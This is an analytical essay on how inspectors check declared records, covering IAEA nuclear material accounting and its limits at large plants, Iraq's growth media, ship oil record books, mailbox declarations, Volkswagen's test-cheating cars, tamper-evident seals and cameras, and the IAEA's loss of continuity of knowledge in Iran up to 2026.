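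The IAEA's glossary describes two ways to hide a theft of nuclear material. The thief can keep honest records and hope that the loss is taken for measurement error, which the agency calls *diversion into MUF* (material unaccounted for). Or he can remove a little from some containers and leave their declared contents unchanged, which it calls *diversion into D*, after the statistic that should reveal it. A careful thief might do some of each to keep both MUF and D below their alarm levels. The inspector's reworked balance helps here because it includes both losses.

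An operator could also record the stolen material as waste, which is a tempting place to hide plutonium because waste is so hard to measure. The glossary uses the term "MUF tuners" for discards, transfers to waste and corrections that an operator can use, if nobody verifies them, to set MUF to any value.

These tests work only if inspectors know how large normal errors are, and for a long time they often didn't. The US Office of Technology Assessment (1995), in *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, an analysis for Congress, found that error data from plutonium plants had often been incomplete or poor, so inspectors "rarely had firm grounds" to challenge an operator. By then the IAEA was building up better error data, with more than 50,000 pairs of operator and inspector measurements from various kinds of plant.

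### The limit at large plants

The IAEA wants to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium, roughly the amount at which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the standard error of its material balance is 1% of that, the error is 80 kg, ten times the loss the IAEA wants to detect.

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this argument in 1990 about a plant that Japan was planning at Rokkasho to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Lyman (2005) reexamined the argument in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* and found it still sound.

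If the inspector accepts false alarms in 5% of years and the errors are normally distributed, she has to set the alarm at 1.64 standard errors, or 132 kg. A theft of 8 kg shifts the expected MUF by only a tenth of a standard error, which raises the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 6%. For that chance to reach 95%, the theft would have to exceed the alarm level by another 1.64 standard errors, for a total of 263 kg, enough for more than thirty bombs by the IAEA's measure.

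Published figures are somewhat lower because they assume less plutonium in the fuel. Miller's threshold was 246 kg. The Office of Technology Assessment put the threshold at 211 kg, with a standard error of 64 kg. It calculated that measurements five times as precise would still leave a threshold of about five bombs' worth of plutonium.

A 6% chance of an alarm is also a weak deterrent, because an honest operator faces a 5% chance anyway. Stealing the plutonium adds only one percentage point, and a thief who sets off an alarm can always claim it was false.

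Critics conclude that the IAEA cannot meet its own goal at such plants. Lyman thinks governments should forbid them unless there is highly credible assurance that every significant theft would be detected in time. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, object that the agency once responded by adopting a laxer goal that its instruments could meet. They also note that the expected error was 1% in both 1990 and 2001. The IAEA's 2022 glossary gives the same figure, though this is a general standard and a particular plant may do better. One study of Thorp, a large British plant, predicted an error of only 6.7 kg after a full washout of the equipment. That prediction relied on design targets, and even if Thorp met them, 22 kg, nearly three bombs' worth, would have to be missing for the chance of detection to reach 95%.

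At a fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, MUF had grown to about 69 kg of plutonium by 1994. The operator believed that the missing plutonium was dust stuck inside the equipment and had built a system to measure it in place. That system had an error of around 15%, or about 10 kg, so it could not rule out the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb. The IAEA asked the operator to cut open the equipment and recover the dust, but the operator balked. According to Lyman, the dispute dragged on until a campaign group, the Nuclear Control Institute, made it public. The operator then spent about $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment, and announced in late 1996 that MUF was below 10 kg. Most of the missing plutonium does seem to have been dust, but finding out took more than two years after the disclosure, while the IAEA's goal is to detect a loss of this kind within one month.

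### The IAEA's reply

IAEA officials have maintained that large plants can be safeguarded, partly by drawing up balances more often. If the 8,000 kg plant closes a balance every month, each one covers about 667 kg, and a 1% error is less than 7 kg. A thief who takes 8 kg all at once then has about a 33% chance of triggering an alarm with the same 5% false-alarm rate. But an honest operator would face at least one false alarm in nearly half of all years.

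Frequent balances help much less against a thief who takes 8 kg in twelve small portions. If the monthly errors are independent, the year's total has a standard error of about 23 kg, and the chance of catching him is about 10%. If the errors are mostly a constant bias, they add up to the same 80 kg as before. An inspector can try to measure the bias during a period when she is sure nobody is stealing, and subtract it afterwards. But the Office of Technology Assessment noted that an operator could spoil this baseline by moving material in and out at random during that period.

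These figures also leave out the error in measuring the stock. Kuperman and colleagues point out that stopping a large plant to clean it out and take an inventory takes about a week, so nobody can do it every week. Inspectors instead have to estimate how much plutonium is in the pipes and tanks while the plant is running, an amount that could be 600 kg at Thorp. Estimates from the 1980s of what frequent balances could detect at a large plant mostly fell between 15 and 30 kg, which is about a tenth of the threshold for an annual balance but still enough for two to four bombs.

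Practice can fall far short of this, as it did at Thorp. In 2001 its owner and Euratom, the European safeguards authority, described near-real-time accounting there as fully operational. A pipe later began to leak into a sealed part of the building, eventually spilling about 83 cubic metres of solution containing some 190 kg of plutonium. Nobody noticed the loss for about eight months. The material accounts gave the first warning, ahead of the safety instruments, when the plant's safeguards staff saw in March 2005 that the plutonium measured on arrival no longer matched what the shippers had declared. Reconciliation caught a fault nobody was looking for, but it would have been much too late to stop a theft.

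The IAEA relies on surveillance for the rest. To obtain 8 kg of plutonium, a thief would have to remove about 4,000 litres of highly radioactive liquid from the building if they took it at the start of the process, but only 30 to 40 litres if they took it near the end. At Rokkasho, the IAEA planned to check the plutonium in process about every ten days, and installed more than 50 measuring or monitoring systems and about 70 cameras. Ehinger and Johnson write that planners had always recognised, as critics argue, that measurements alone would not be sensitive enough to detect the loss of a significant quantity.

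How much the cameras and monitors make up for this is still disputed. Kuperman and colleagues call them a useful complement to better accounting but no substitute for it, because seals and cameras can't cover many of the pipes, valves and pumps. The Office of Technology Assessment counted more than 1,000 places in a large plant where lines pass through the radiation shielding, and acknowledged that the value of surveillance is hard to quantify. It also reported a broader defence, which is that the 8 kg threshold is somewhat arbitrary, that accounting does catch very large thefts, and that a government that wanted a few bombs might find it easier to build a small secret plant. That defence is fair for governments but offers little reassurance about an employee who wants to steal enough for one bomb.

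### Iraq's growth media

Reconciliation works far better when the discrepancy is very large and someone else holds half the records. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons. Iraq told UNSCOM's inspectors that it had done only a little research on biological agents.

Laboratories grow bacteria in a nutrient mixture called growth medium. Hospitals use it to identify infections, and a weapons programme would use it to produce anthrax. UNSCOM learned from suppliers abroad that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of it in 1988. Iraq said it was for hospitals, but its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year. At that rate the shipments would have lasted nearly two centuries, and growth medium keeps for only a few years. Much of it had also come in large drums, whereas hospital laboratories buy small packets because the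 medium spoils once opened.

The inspectors could find only about 22 tonnes. Iraq said it had sent the other 17 tonnes to provincial hospitals, where rioters had destroyed it. In April 1995 UNSCOM told the Security Council that Iraq had failed to account for the material and had probably bought it for weapons. On 1 July Iraq admitted producing anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin in bulk. It did not admit filling bombs and missile warheads with them until August, after Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programmes, defected to Jordan.

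The discrepancy was clear without a standard error, because the gap was about eighty times a year's legitimate use and the import figures came from companies that Iraq could not pressure. But the balance showed only that the medium was gone, and establishing what had happened to it took Iraq's admissions and a defector.

People later read too much into the same gap. Iraq said it had destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 but could not document this, and inspectors could never reconcile the growth medium it had imported with the amount of agent it said it had made. In 2003, as part of its case for war, the US government cited the anthrax that Iraq could have produced. After the invasion, American search teams found no stockpile.

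### Oil record books

Ships produce two kinds of oily waste. Water and leaked oil collect in the bilge, at the bottom of the engine room, and cleaning heavy fuel leaves a sludge. Under MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, the crew may pump bilge water overboard only after a separator has reduced its oil content to 15 parts per million. They must burn the sludge or unload it ashore. Engineers record each operation in an *oil record book*, with the tank and the quantity.

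Doing this properly takes time and money, and nobody is watching at sea. When the ship reaches port, an inspector can check the book in several ways. She can have the crew measure the depth of liquid in the tanks (a *sounding*) and see whether the volumes match the latest entries. She can also look at the engineers' own daily notes of soundings, which they tend to keep honestly because they need them to run the ship. If the notes show a tank dropping by 10 cubic metres overnight and the book has no entry for it, someone has to explain where the contents went.

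A false entry may exceed what the equipment can do. Sludge usually amounts to 1 to 2% of the heavy fuel a ship burns, so a ship that burns 40 tonnes a day might produce 18 tonnes of sludge in a month. Suppose the book records that the crew incinerated all of it, about 18,000 litres, in an incinerator that can burn 20 litres an hour. This would take 900 hours, but a thirty-day month has only 720. On newer ships, the meter that checks the oil content of the water also stores the times and readings of each discharge for at least eighteen months, so an inspector can compare these with the book line by line.

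American prosecutors have built many cases on mismatches of this kind. The United States generally can't prosecute a foreign ship for dumping oil on the high seas, but it can prosecute for bringing a false record book into an American port. A federal appeals court upheld this approach in 2008 in *United States v. Jho*. Because the offence is the false record, the prosecutor doesn't have to prove exactly where the oil went. A mismatch can therefore lead to a fine, which the IAEA can't usually expect from a large MUF.

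### When the records agree

In the largest of these cases, reconciling the ship's records would probably not have exposed the illegal dumping, because the records agreed with each other. Princess Cruise Lines agreed in 2016 to plead guilty and pay $40 million after engineers on the *Caribbean Princess* pumped oily waste into the sea through a bypass pipe. During one discharge off the English coast in 2013, they also ran clean seawater through the ship's proper equipment so that it would digitally record a lawful discharge. The company was caught because a newly hired engineer reported the pipe to the British authorities. US law encourages such reports by letting courts award up to half of certain fines to the whistleblower.

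Two records are better evidence than one only if the operator would have trouble falsifying both. A supplier's invoice is good evidence because the supplier has to keep its own books and consider its other customers. Two logs from the same engine room are much weaker evidence, and two files from the same computer may be hardly better than one.

An operator can also leave both the receipt and the shipment of material out of the books. If a centrifuge plant takes in undeclared uranium, enriches it and sends all of it out again, material unaccounted for (MUF) is the same as if nothing had happened. To detect this, inspectors would have to notice the extra electricity use or the truck carrying the uranium.

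Some misuse consumes no extra resources. If an operator logs forbidden work as calibration, the reported hours and the electricity bill are still correct. A balance can reveal the false entry only if the two kinds of work differ in some measured quantity. Finding such a quantity is also the main difficulty in drawing up balances for computing.

Operators can use the same physical stock to support two false declarations. Suppose two plants have each lost the same amount of material. If an inspector visits them a week apart, the operators can truck one good batch from the first plant to the second between visits, and she will count it twice. The IAEA calls this *borrowing*. Comparing either plant's books with its own store won't expose it, so the agency inspects both plants at the same time, or at short notice on a randomly chosen date.

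## Site visits and declarations fixed in advance

An inspector who arrives without warning can count a batch before anyone trucks it to another plant. But her count shows only what was there that day, while a usage log covers all the days she wasn't there.

An inspector at machine 4 can see that it exists, read its serial number, compare its parts with the design, and watch what it is doing. She can check what it did last month only indirectly, by looking for evidence that fits the log or conflicts with it, such as wear, residues or a half-finished job. In a data centre, she could match every chip to a list of serial numbers, but the job they are running might have started that morning, so it wouldn't show how they were used before then.

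The same gap exists at a nuclear reactor. Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020), in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*, distinguish removing declared fuel from misusing the reactor. An inspector who counts the fuel will notice if any is missing. But an operator could make plutonium by putting undeclared uranium in or around the core. If he removes that uranium before the inspector arrives, she will still find all the declared fuel in place.

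Some activities leave traces that last until the next visit. IAEA inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and a laboratory can analyse single particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. Before entering, the team may wipe its own hands and clothes so the laboratory can tell whether the inspectors brought a suspicious particle with them. A particle of highly enriched uranium shows that such material was there at some point, but not how long the plant spent making it.

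Goldston, Walker and Glaser calculate that an operator who reconfigured one eighth of a large centrifuge plant could produce 17 significant quantities of weapons-usable uranium in a month. For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA sets a significant quantity at 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need. Inspectors who come once a month therefore need a way to use each visit as evidence about the weeks before it.

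### Mailbox declarations

Inspectors can use surprise visits to test a record that the operator has already completed. *Field Test of Short-Notice Random Inspections for Inventory-Change Verification* (Fishbone, Moussalli and colleagues, 1994) gives three conditions for drawing conclusions about a whole year from a random sample. Every item must be available for selection. The operator must declare each item's contents before learning which items the inspector will check. After learning that an item has been chosen, the operator must not alter it before the inspector measures it.

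A *mailbox* meets the second condition. It is a record that only inspectors can open. The operator can add entries but can't change them afterwards. Gordon and Sanborn, two researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, worked out the theory in 1984 for a planned centrifuge plant.

To see why the order matters, suppose that an operator has secretly emptied 50 of his 1,000 cylinders. If he can finish his books after the inspector has picked her sample, he writes down the true weight of any emptied cylinder she has picked, accepting a small loss on the books, and a false weight for all the others. Whether she weighs ten cylinders or 500, the records will match. If he had to declare all 1,000 weights the day before, he would have had to falsify 50 of them without knowing where she would look, and 59 random checks would probably expose at least one. (For a computer log, a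 hash commitment, a short digital fingerprint of the file, can fix the record in the same way.)

From December 1997 to July 1998, the IAEA used a mailbox at an enrichment plant in Portsmouth, Ohio, that was diluting highly enriched uranium the United States no longer needed for defence. *The "Mailbox" Computer System for the IAEA Verification Experiment on HEU Downblending* (Aronson and Gordon, 2000) describes the procedure. Whenever a worker connected or disconnected a cylinder, he wrote down the time and the cylinder's number, weight and position, then faxed the sheet to a control room. The control room manager typed the figures into an ordinary computer and copied them to a floppy disk.

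He then took the disk to the mailbox, a second computer in a sealed metal case with no keyboard. When he switched it on, the screen showed the question "Are you an inspector?" He couldn't answer yes without a keyboard, so after a few seconds the program read his disk. It added his entries to the file, each stamped with the time on the mailbox's clock. If he found a mistake later, he had to submit another entry marked as a correction.

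The inspectors came at short notice, checked their seals, plugged in the keyboard and copied the file. A program on their laptop listed the cylinders that should be at each of nine feed stations at that moment, and they went to check. They could measure the enrichment of every cylinder there and have up to four weighed. The plant had agreed to leave each cylinder connected for a minimum of 18 to 186 hours, depending on its size and contents, so that nobody could quickly remove a suspect one. Scales under the cylinders and two cameras covered the periods between visits and between the inspectors' arrival and their measurements.

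A mailbox also helps inspectors, to some extent, check that declarations are complete. Usually an inspector who finds an extra cylinder has to find out whether the operator would have declared it later. At Portsmouth, the operator had already declared what should be at every station, so he would have had to explain an extra cylinder immediately.

Inspectors made five short-notice visits and two scheduled ones. The IAEA concluded with high confidence that the plant had diluted 3.7 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. The plant had diluted the rest of the programme's original 13.2 tonnes before the experiment began, and could not submit mailbox declarations for those months afterwards.

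The operators made many data-entry errors. The IAEA wanted entries close to real time, day and night, so production workers entered the data. Aronson and Gordon think the accounting staff would probably have avoided the errors but could not have kept up with the schedule. The plant's other logs helped the two sides resolve all the discrepancies except those for one cylinder.

Accepting later entries would have given the accountants time to get the figures right, but it would also have weakened the test. An operator who has a day to make an entry can wait to see whether an inspector comes, and falsify the entry only if none does.

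### How much of the year a few visits cover

Inspectors can pick only items that are still on site when they arrive. Fishbone and colleagues tested this at a Westinghouse factory in South Carolina that made reactor fuel. For six months in 1993, the staff made daily declarations totaling about 2,700 entries and covering some 1,000 fuel assemblies (the bundles of rods that go into a reactor). IAEA inspectors came unannounced eight times and stayed two or three days each time. They needed about three hours after arriving to identify the assemblies they would verify.

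On an average visit, the mailbox listed about 160 assemblies on site. Only about 24 of them were still within the period when the factory was supposed to hold them, which was seven days at first and four from July. Over eight visits, this smaller group totaled about 190 assemblies, a fifth of production. The inspectors took about five measurements per visit from this group, or roughly 40 in all.

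An operator who had falsified an assembly would ship it as soon as he could, which makes the other assemblies on site less useful as evidence. Even in an honest trial, the factory did not always keep to the agreed times, because production needs came first. About 20% of assemblies left storage for packing within four days. For about 1%, the first declaration arrived on the day of packing, which left practically no time to check them.

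The trial showed that the procedure was workable at a large factory. It did not measure how often inspectors would catch false entries, because that would have required planting some.

Longer holding times allow fewer visits, but operators dislike having finished goods stand idle. Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006), in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, calculated this trade-off for a medium-sized centrifuge plant, where the IAEA wants a 50% chance of detecting the loss of 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium within a year. With six visits a year, the plant would have to hold each cylinder for 32 days; with ten, 20 days; with 14, 14 days; and with 18, 11 days. In each case, visits multiplied by days comes to about 200, just over half the days in a year, so a given cylinder has a roughly even chance of being there for a visit. They judged that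 10 to 14 visits a year would suit both sides.

The same visits could also catch an operator who feeds undeclared uranium through the plant, which would not show up in a material balance. If he diverts a fifth of the plant's capacity, he needs 19 days to produce 75 kg of uranium-235, and undeclared cylinders are connected on all of those days. If he stops for the two-week annual stocktaking, he has 351 days to choose from, and by the formula for independent random draws, 13 random visits give about a 50% chance that at least one falls on one of the 19 days. A slower operator is easier to catch. If he uses a tenth of the capacity, he needs 37 days, and seven visits give about the same chance. If he used the whole plant, which Boyer and colleagues consider unlikely, he would need only four days, and the inspectors would have to come 61 times. Random visits at any practical rate would nearly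 always miss the misuse of equipment that can do serious harm in an afternoon.

The formula also assumes that the cylinders are still connected when the inspector reaches them. The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection where a plant handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere, although it may make some routine inspections without notice. Operators of centrifuge plants agreed in 1983 to let inspectors into the centrifuge halls within two hours. Two hours may be enough to unhook a cylinder, so Boyer and colleagues propose cameras that inspectors switch on as the inspection begins.

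By their count, inspectors already visited centrifuge plants as many as 17 to 21 times a year but had no means of detecting this kind of production. They proposed replacing the monthly visits with 14 random ones, plus the annual stocktaking, which would take the same effort or slightly more. Most of the gain would therefore come from the timing of the visits and the fixed declarations.

Money was a reason for the method from the start. Eberhard and Kessler (1990), in *Short Notice Random Inspections*, note that the IAEA's duties had grown for a decade while its budget, after inflation, had not. Japan later adopted mailboxes and random inspections at its fuel factories. Osabe and Okamura, in *Introduction of SNRI into an LEU Fabrication Plant*, expected fewer routine visits and better detection if inspectors carried out the method ideally. Kumakura, in *Modification of Short Notice Random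 Inspection approach for LEU fuel handling facility*, argues for considering deterrence when setting the number of visits, since an operator who can't predict a visit may behave well even if the chance of one is modest. This deterrence depends on the penalty, as it does with the light sampling in the British Columbia fishery.

According to the IAEA's glossary, these inspections at fuel factories aim for 100% coverage of transfers within a country. Inspectors measure only a sample of the shipments, but every shipment is supposed to have some chance of being selected.

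### Managed access

An inspector who can enter a plant at an hour's notice may see things that its owner has good reason to hide. A centrifuge design, for example, is a commercial secret that would also help someone enrich uranium for a bomb. Under *managed access*, the site conceals such things but still lets the inspector answer her question.

The IAEA's rule on managed access comes from the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places than the basic agreement does. A state may ask for it to protect commercial secrets or information useful to bomb-makers, or for safety or security reasons, and may say in advance where it will want managed access. The arrangements must still let the agency do what is necessary for "credible assurance" that the place has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

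How well this works depends on what the inspector needs to know. The owner can cover the control panels with sheets and still let her count whether a room holds nine machines or ten. But if she needs to know what machine 4 is working on, the answer may be the information the owner wants to keep secret.

At Portsmouth, the cylinder data were classified, so the plant could not fax them to Vienna as the Westinghouse factory had done. The mailbox stayed on site, and the inspectors took their copies under an agreed handling procedure. Heated enclosures hid most of the 240 metres of pipe that carried the highly enriched uranium. On each visit, the inspectors checked the pipe against its drawings at five randomly chosen places, and they used pressure and flow tests to confirm where the uranium could go. The enclosures were there to keep the pipe warm, but a site with secrets could also keep its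 equipment covered and uncover a few places chosen by the inspector.

States and inspectors can still disagree about how much a site may hide, because the protocol leaves them to agree on the arrangements and they may have different ideas of what is "necessary". A state can object that an inspector with unrestricted access to a building might pass its secrets to a competitor or a foreign army. The inspector can answer that a state with a hidden weapons programme would make the same objection. Both are right, so a request for screens is poor evidence of guilt, but the inspector can fairly insist on another way of getting her answer. The protocol partly supports her by requiring a state that can't provide access, in certain cases, to make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means or at a neighbouring location.

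The alternative is to let inspectors see the secrets and require them to keep them confidential. Under its regulation, the European Commission, which runs its own nuclear inspections in the European Union, should make every effort to protect the commercial, technological and industrial secrets it learns. This is simpler than covering things up, but the operator has to trust the inspectors, which would be much harder for rival powers than for companies under the same courts.

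### Volkswagen's diesel cars

An inspector with full access and perfect instruments will still get the wrong answer if the equipment behaves differently during the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this for years. Regulators relied on laboratory tests to approve cars for sale. In these tests, a car runs on rollers through a set pattern of speeds while instruments analyse its exhaust. Volkswagen programmed its cars to recognise the test and run their pollution controls fully only then.

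The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, had no such scheme in mind when it commissioned West Virginia University to test European-style diesel cars on American roads. Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the university's engineers, recalls that the team proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000, and that "serendipity played a major role". The ICCT asked for cars certified to the American standard, and the engineers tested a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5.

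Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted each car with a portable instrument that measured its exhaust while it was driven over set routes with varied conditions. One car also made a trip of nearly 4,000 km, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. According to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.*, two of the three cars were also tested on rollers at the California regulator's laboratory, so each car's emissions on the road and in the laboratory could be compared.

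WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that on the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, and the other emitted 5 to 20 times the permitted amount. A faulty instrument could hardly explain this, because even if the readings had been double the true values, the first car would still have emitted at least seven times the limit. California's regulator then pursued the matter.

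The laboratory readings were also *accurate*, in that they gave the true amount of pollution leaving the exhaust during the test, but they were not *representative* of the driving that nobody had measured. Better instruments or more laboratory tests would not have helped, because they would only have shown more precisely how the cars behaved in laboratories.

The road tests of three cars under ordinary conditions were enough to show that the laboratory results could not be trusted as a guide to emissions on the road, though they couldn't show what the average diesel emits. Estimating that average takes far more work. The ICCT followed with a study of 15 diesel cars on 97 trips, totaling more than 140 hours of driving, which ICCT (2014) calls the most comprehensive of its kind to that date. Six years later, ICCT (2020) still listed as unknown whether other cars had unidentified cheating software.

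A random inspection date stops an operator from planning around the visit, but he can still react to it if he can change what his equipment is doing before the inspector reaches it from the gate. The mailbox inspections handle this fairly well because uranium cylinders are heavy and slow to empty, and because the scales and cameras keep recording when no inspector is there. For equipment that can switch tasks in seconds, the inspector needs measurements that the operator can't distinguish from normal operation.

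### Interviews

Someone who had worked on Volkswagen's engine software could have quickly explained the road results. Inspectors routinely talk to staff. At a British enrichment plant run by Urenco, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) checked the nuclear accounting system by talking to staff as well as reviewing records, according to its *Capenhurst Works UUK* (2024). Inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also interview operators, review documents and walk through the plant.

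Interviews are most useful for learning how people do a job, which may differ from the written procedure. A clerk can explain who can change an entry, or why machine 4 needed so much calibration in March. At the Westinghouse factory, the mailbox, the plant's list and the assemblies on the floor did not always match, partly because items kept moving while the inspectors counted. The inspectors resolved the differences by reading the source documents and asking the staff.

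An employee's word is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. She may be loyal to the company, believe in the project, or fear for her job or, in a dictatorship, her family. She can't speak freely with her manager in the room, and even if she is honest, she may know only her own part of the work. Inspectors can interview people separately and ask about details they can check elsewhere, but well-rehearsed staff can still mislead them. The engineer who exposed the *Caribbean Princess* was new to the ship, and Hussein Kamel talked after he had left Iraq. Inspectors can't count on meeting someone like that, so they should use what staff tell them mainly to decide which records and machines to check next.

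## Checking the recording device and handling gaps in its record

Inspectors can't stay at a plant all year, so they leave recording devices behind. The IAEA has 1,563 surveillance cameras and 24,800 seals, some of them on its own equipment, according to figures published by the American Nuclear Society. A camera's record is useful only if the camera was working, pointed at the right thing and not tampered with.

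Suppose an inspector has put a camera in the room with machine 4 and a power meter on the machine's cable, and a manager wants to do forbidden work there at night. He could open the camera and swap its memory card, unplug it, or prop a photograph of the idle machine in front of the lens. He could alter the pictures after they leave the camera. He could turn down the meter's sensitivity, or power the machine through a second cable that bypasses the meter.

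A seal on the camera's housing protects the memory card. The inspector threads a wire through the latch and joins its ends inside a small metal cap, which nobody can open without damaging it. The seal is *tamper-evident*, meaning that interference leaves a trace an inspector can find, though it won't keep the manager out. The manager might cut the seal off and fit a copy, so IAEA staff record the random scratches inside each cap before it goes to a plant and compare them when it comes back. A broken metal seal doesn't show when it was broken. Some electronic seals send light through a loop of optical fibre and log the time whenever someone opens the loop, which can narrow the period in doubt from months to minutes. Neither kind helps if the manager can unscrew the hinges, so the inspector has to examine the whole housing.

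The camera signs each picture so that alterations can be detected. It computes a short code from the picture, the time and a secret key stored inside the housing, and the code no longer matches if anyone changes even one pixel. Deleting a whole picture would leave the other codes valid, so the camera also numbers its pictures or uses each code to compute the next. The manager could still forge pictures if he copied the key, so the key needs a seal too, or a sensor that erases it when someone opens the housing.

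Encryption hides data from outsiders, which signing does not do. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011), the agency's installed systems have features to protect both the authenticity and the confidentiality of their data. When digital cameras were replacing analogue video, Nuclear Engineering International reported that better protection of both was among the expected benefits. A state that worries about spying may prefer data that the inspectors' device has signed but not encrypted, because its own officials can then read everything that leaves the site.

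No signature can show that the scene in front of a camera was real. If someone places a photograph in front of the lens, the camera will still produce validly signed images. An inspector might notice that a clock in the images has stopped, and a second camera at another angle makes this deception much harder.

The device's *health record* logs voltage, temperature, restarts and remaining memory, so it shows when the device lost power, for example because someone unplugged it. If a camera lost power from 02:10 to 02:50 and the whole building did too, the cause was probably a power cut, though the operator may also control the building's power. If only the camera went off, the inspector can ask the manager why. Devices that send a regular signal to headquarters let inspectors learn of a failure the same day, when they may still be able to shorten it. The IAEA monitors 137 facilities remotely,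 according to the American Nuclear Society.

The inspector checks the meter by *calibration*, connecting a load whose power she knows and seeing whether the reading agrees. The load should be her own, because a meter that is off by 5% will pass if the operator's reference is off by the same amount. If the meter fails, every reading since the last test it passed is in doubt, so testing monthly instead of yearly limits how much of the record she can lose. The manager might also correct the meter before each test and make it read low again afterwards, much as Volkswagen's cars met emissions limits only in the laboratory. The remedy is again to test on dates he can't predict.

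A meter could pass every test while a second cable carries power around it. To find that cable, the inspector has to trace the wiring and compare it with the plant's drawings.

### Sharing a device with the operator

Operators often need the same measurements as inspectors, and there may be room or money for only one instrument. If the operator reads the meter first and passes the figures on, the inspector is still relying on the operator's report. A better arrangement splits the signal inside a sealed box next to the sensor, sending one copy to the operator's control room and a signed copy to the inspector. The inspector can then check whether the operator changed any figures before reporting them.

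Comparing the two copies won't reveal a fault in the sensor itself, since both would contain it. The inspector should therefore calibrate the sensor herself, control its settings, and keep at least one portable instrument that the operator never handles. The plant should also be able to run without altering the shared device, or its staff will have a legitimate reason to open it.

Inspectorates also share equipment with each other. In 1992 the IAEA and Euratom agreed to use common equipment and approaches in much of Europe. The IAEA says the aim is to save equipment and effort while keeping its ability to verify independently.

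### Continuity of knowledge

Suppose an inspector measures the contents of 200 containers in January, seals the store and points a camera at its only door. In June she checks the seal and reviews the video. If both are in order, she has *continuity of knowledge*, an unbroken record that lets her rely on January's measurements without measuring again.

Now suppose that someone broke the seal in March and that the camera was off for an hour at about that time. Although the camera worked for 99.98% of the six months, someone could have emptied several containers in that hour. The later video shows only that nothing more left the store, so the inspector no longer knows how much material it has held since March.

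In this case she can recover it by checking a random sample of the containers. If a theft that mattered would involve at least ten containers, checking 52 gives her a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, assuming she recognises it. A second device that doesn't share the camera's weaknesses could have saved her this work. For example, if the seal had survived, the hour without video would hardly have mattered.

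A gap in machine 4's hour meter does less damage, because an hour without readings hides at most one hour of running. Gaps are harder to handle at a workshop that makes durable goods. If a workshop can produce ten centrifuges a day, a one-day camera failure leaves inspectors unsure about at most ten centrifuges, and a one-year failure about 3,650. They can't resolve this by remeasuring a known stock, because they don't know how many centrifuges to look for or where they are. Inspectors faced roughly this problem in Iran.

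### Iran, 2021 to 2026

Under the 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The deal let the IAEA monitor the programme much more closely than ordinary safeguards do. The agency continuously watched the equipment that made rotor tubes (the spinning cylinders in a centrifuge) and bellows (the flexible joints that connect sections of some rotors). This let it track the supply of centrifuges before Iran installed them.

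The United States withdrew in May 2018. A year later Iran began dropping its commitments step by step, and on 23 February 2021 it stopped implementing them altogether, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran also stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access.

The cameras kept running for a time, but Iran held the recordings and the agency couldn't view them. Inspectors still needed to visit the cameras to service them and replace full storage media. According to Crisis Group, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told its board in September 2021 that Iran's failure to answer requests for these visits was seriously weakening the agency's ability to maintain continuity of knowledge. After a joint statement on 12 September, Iran allowed the visits everywhere except a workshop for centrifuge parts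 at Karaj. Crisis Group reports that Iran said the workshop was still under security and judicial investigation and wasn't covered by the statement. In November, Grossi told the board that the lack of access was "seriously affecting" the agency's ability to restore continuity of knowledge there, according to The Jerusalem Post.

The two sides had agreed to keep the recordings in Iran under joint seals, which protected them from tampering by either side. But inspectors could learn nothing from the recordings unless they could watch them.

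In June 2022 Iran removed all the surveillance and monitoring equipment that the IAEA had installed for the 2015 nuclear deal. The agency says that as a result it lost continuity of knowledge about the production and stock of centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and that it will not be able to restore that continuity.

Inspectors continued their ordinary inspections of Iran's declared nuclear plants. By June 2025 they knew of more than 20,000 centrifuges installed at the three declared enrichment plants, and they visited two of those plants on 10 and 11 June. They did not know how many other centrifuges Iran had made and stored elsewhere.

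Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. The agency estimated that when the attacks began Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60%, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. At 60%, the 440.9 kg would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month (Liechtenstein, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify*).

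In September 2025, Iran and the agency agreed on procedures for resuming inspections, but Iran declared the agreement terminated in November. By February 2026, Iran had nevertheless let inspectors make at least one visit to each facility unaffected by the attacks, except a power plant under construction. All inspections stopped after the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February.

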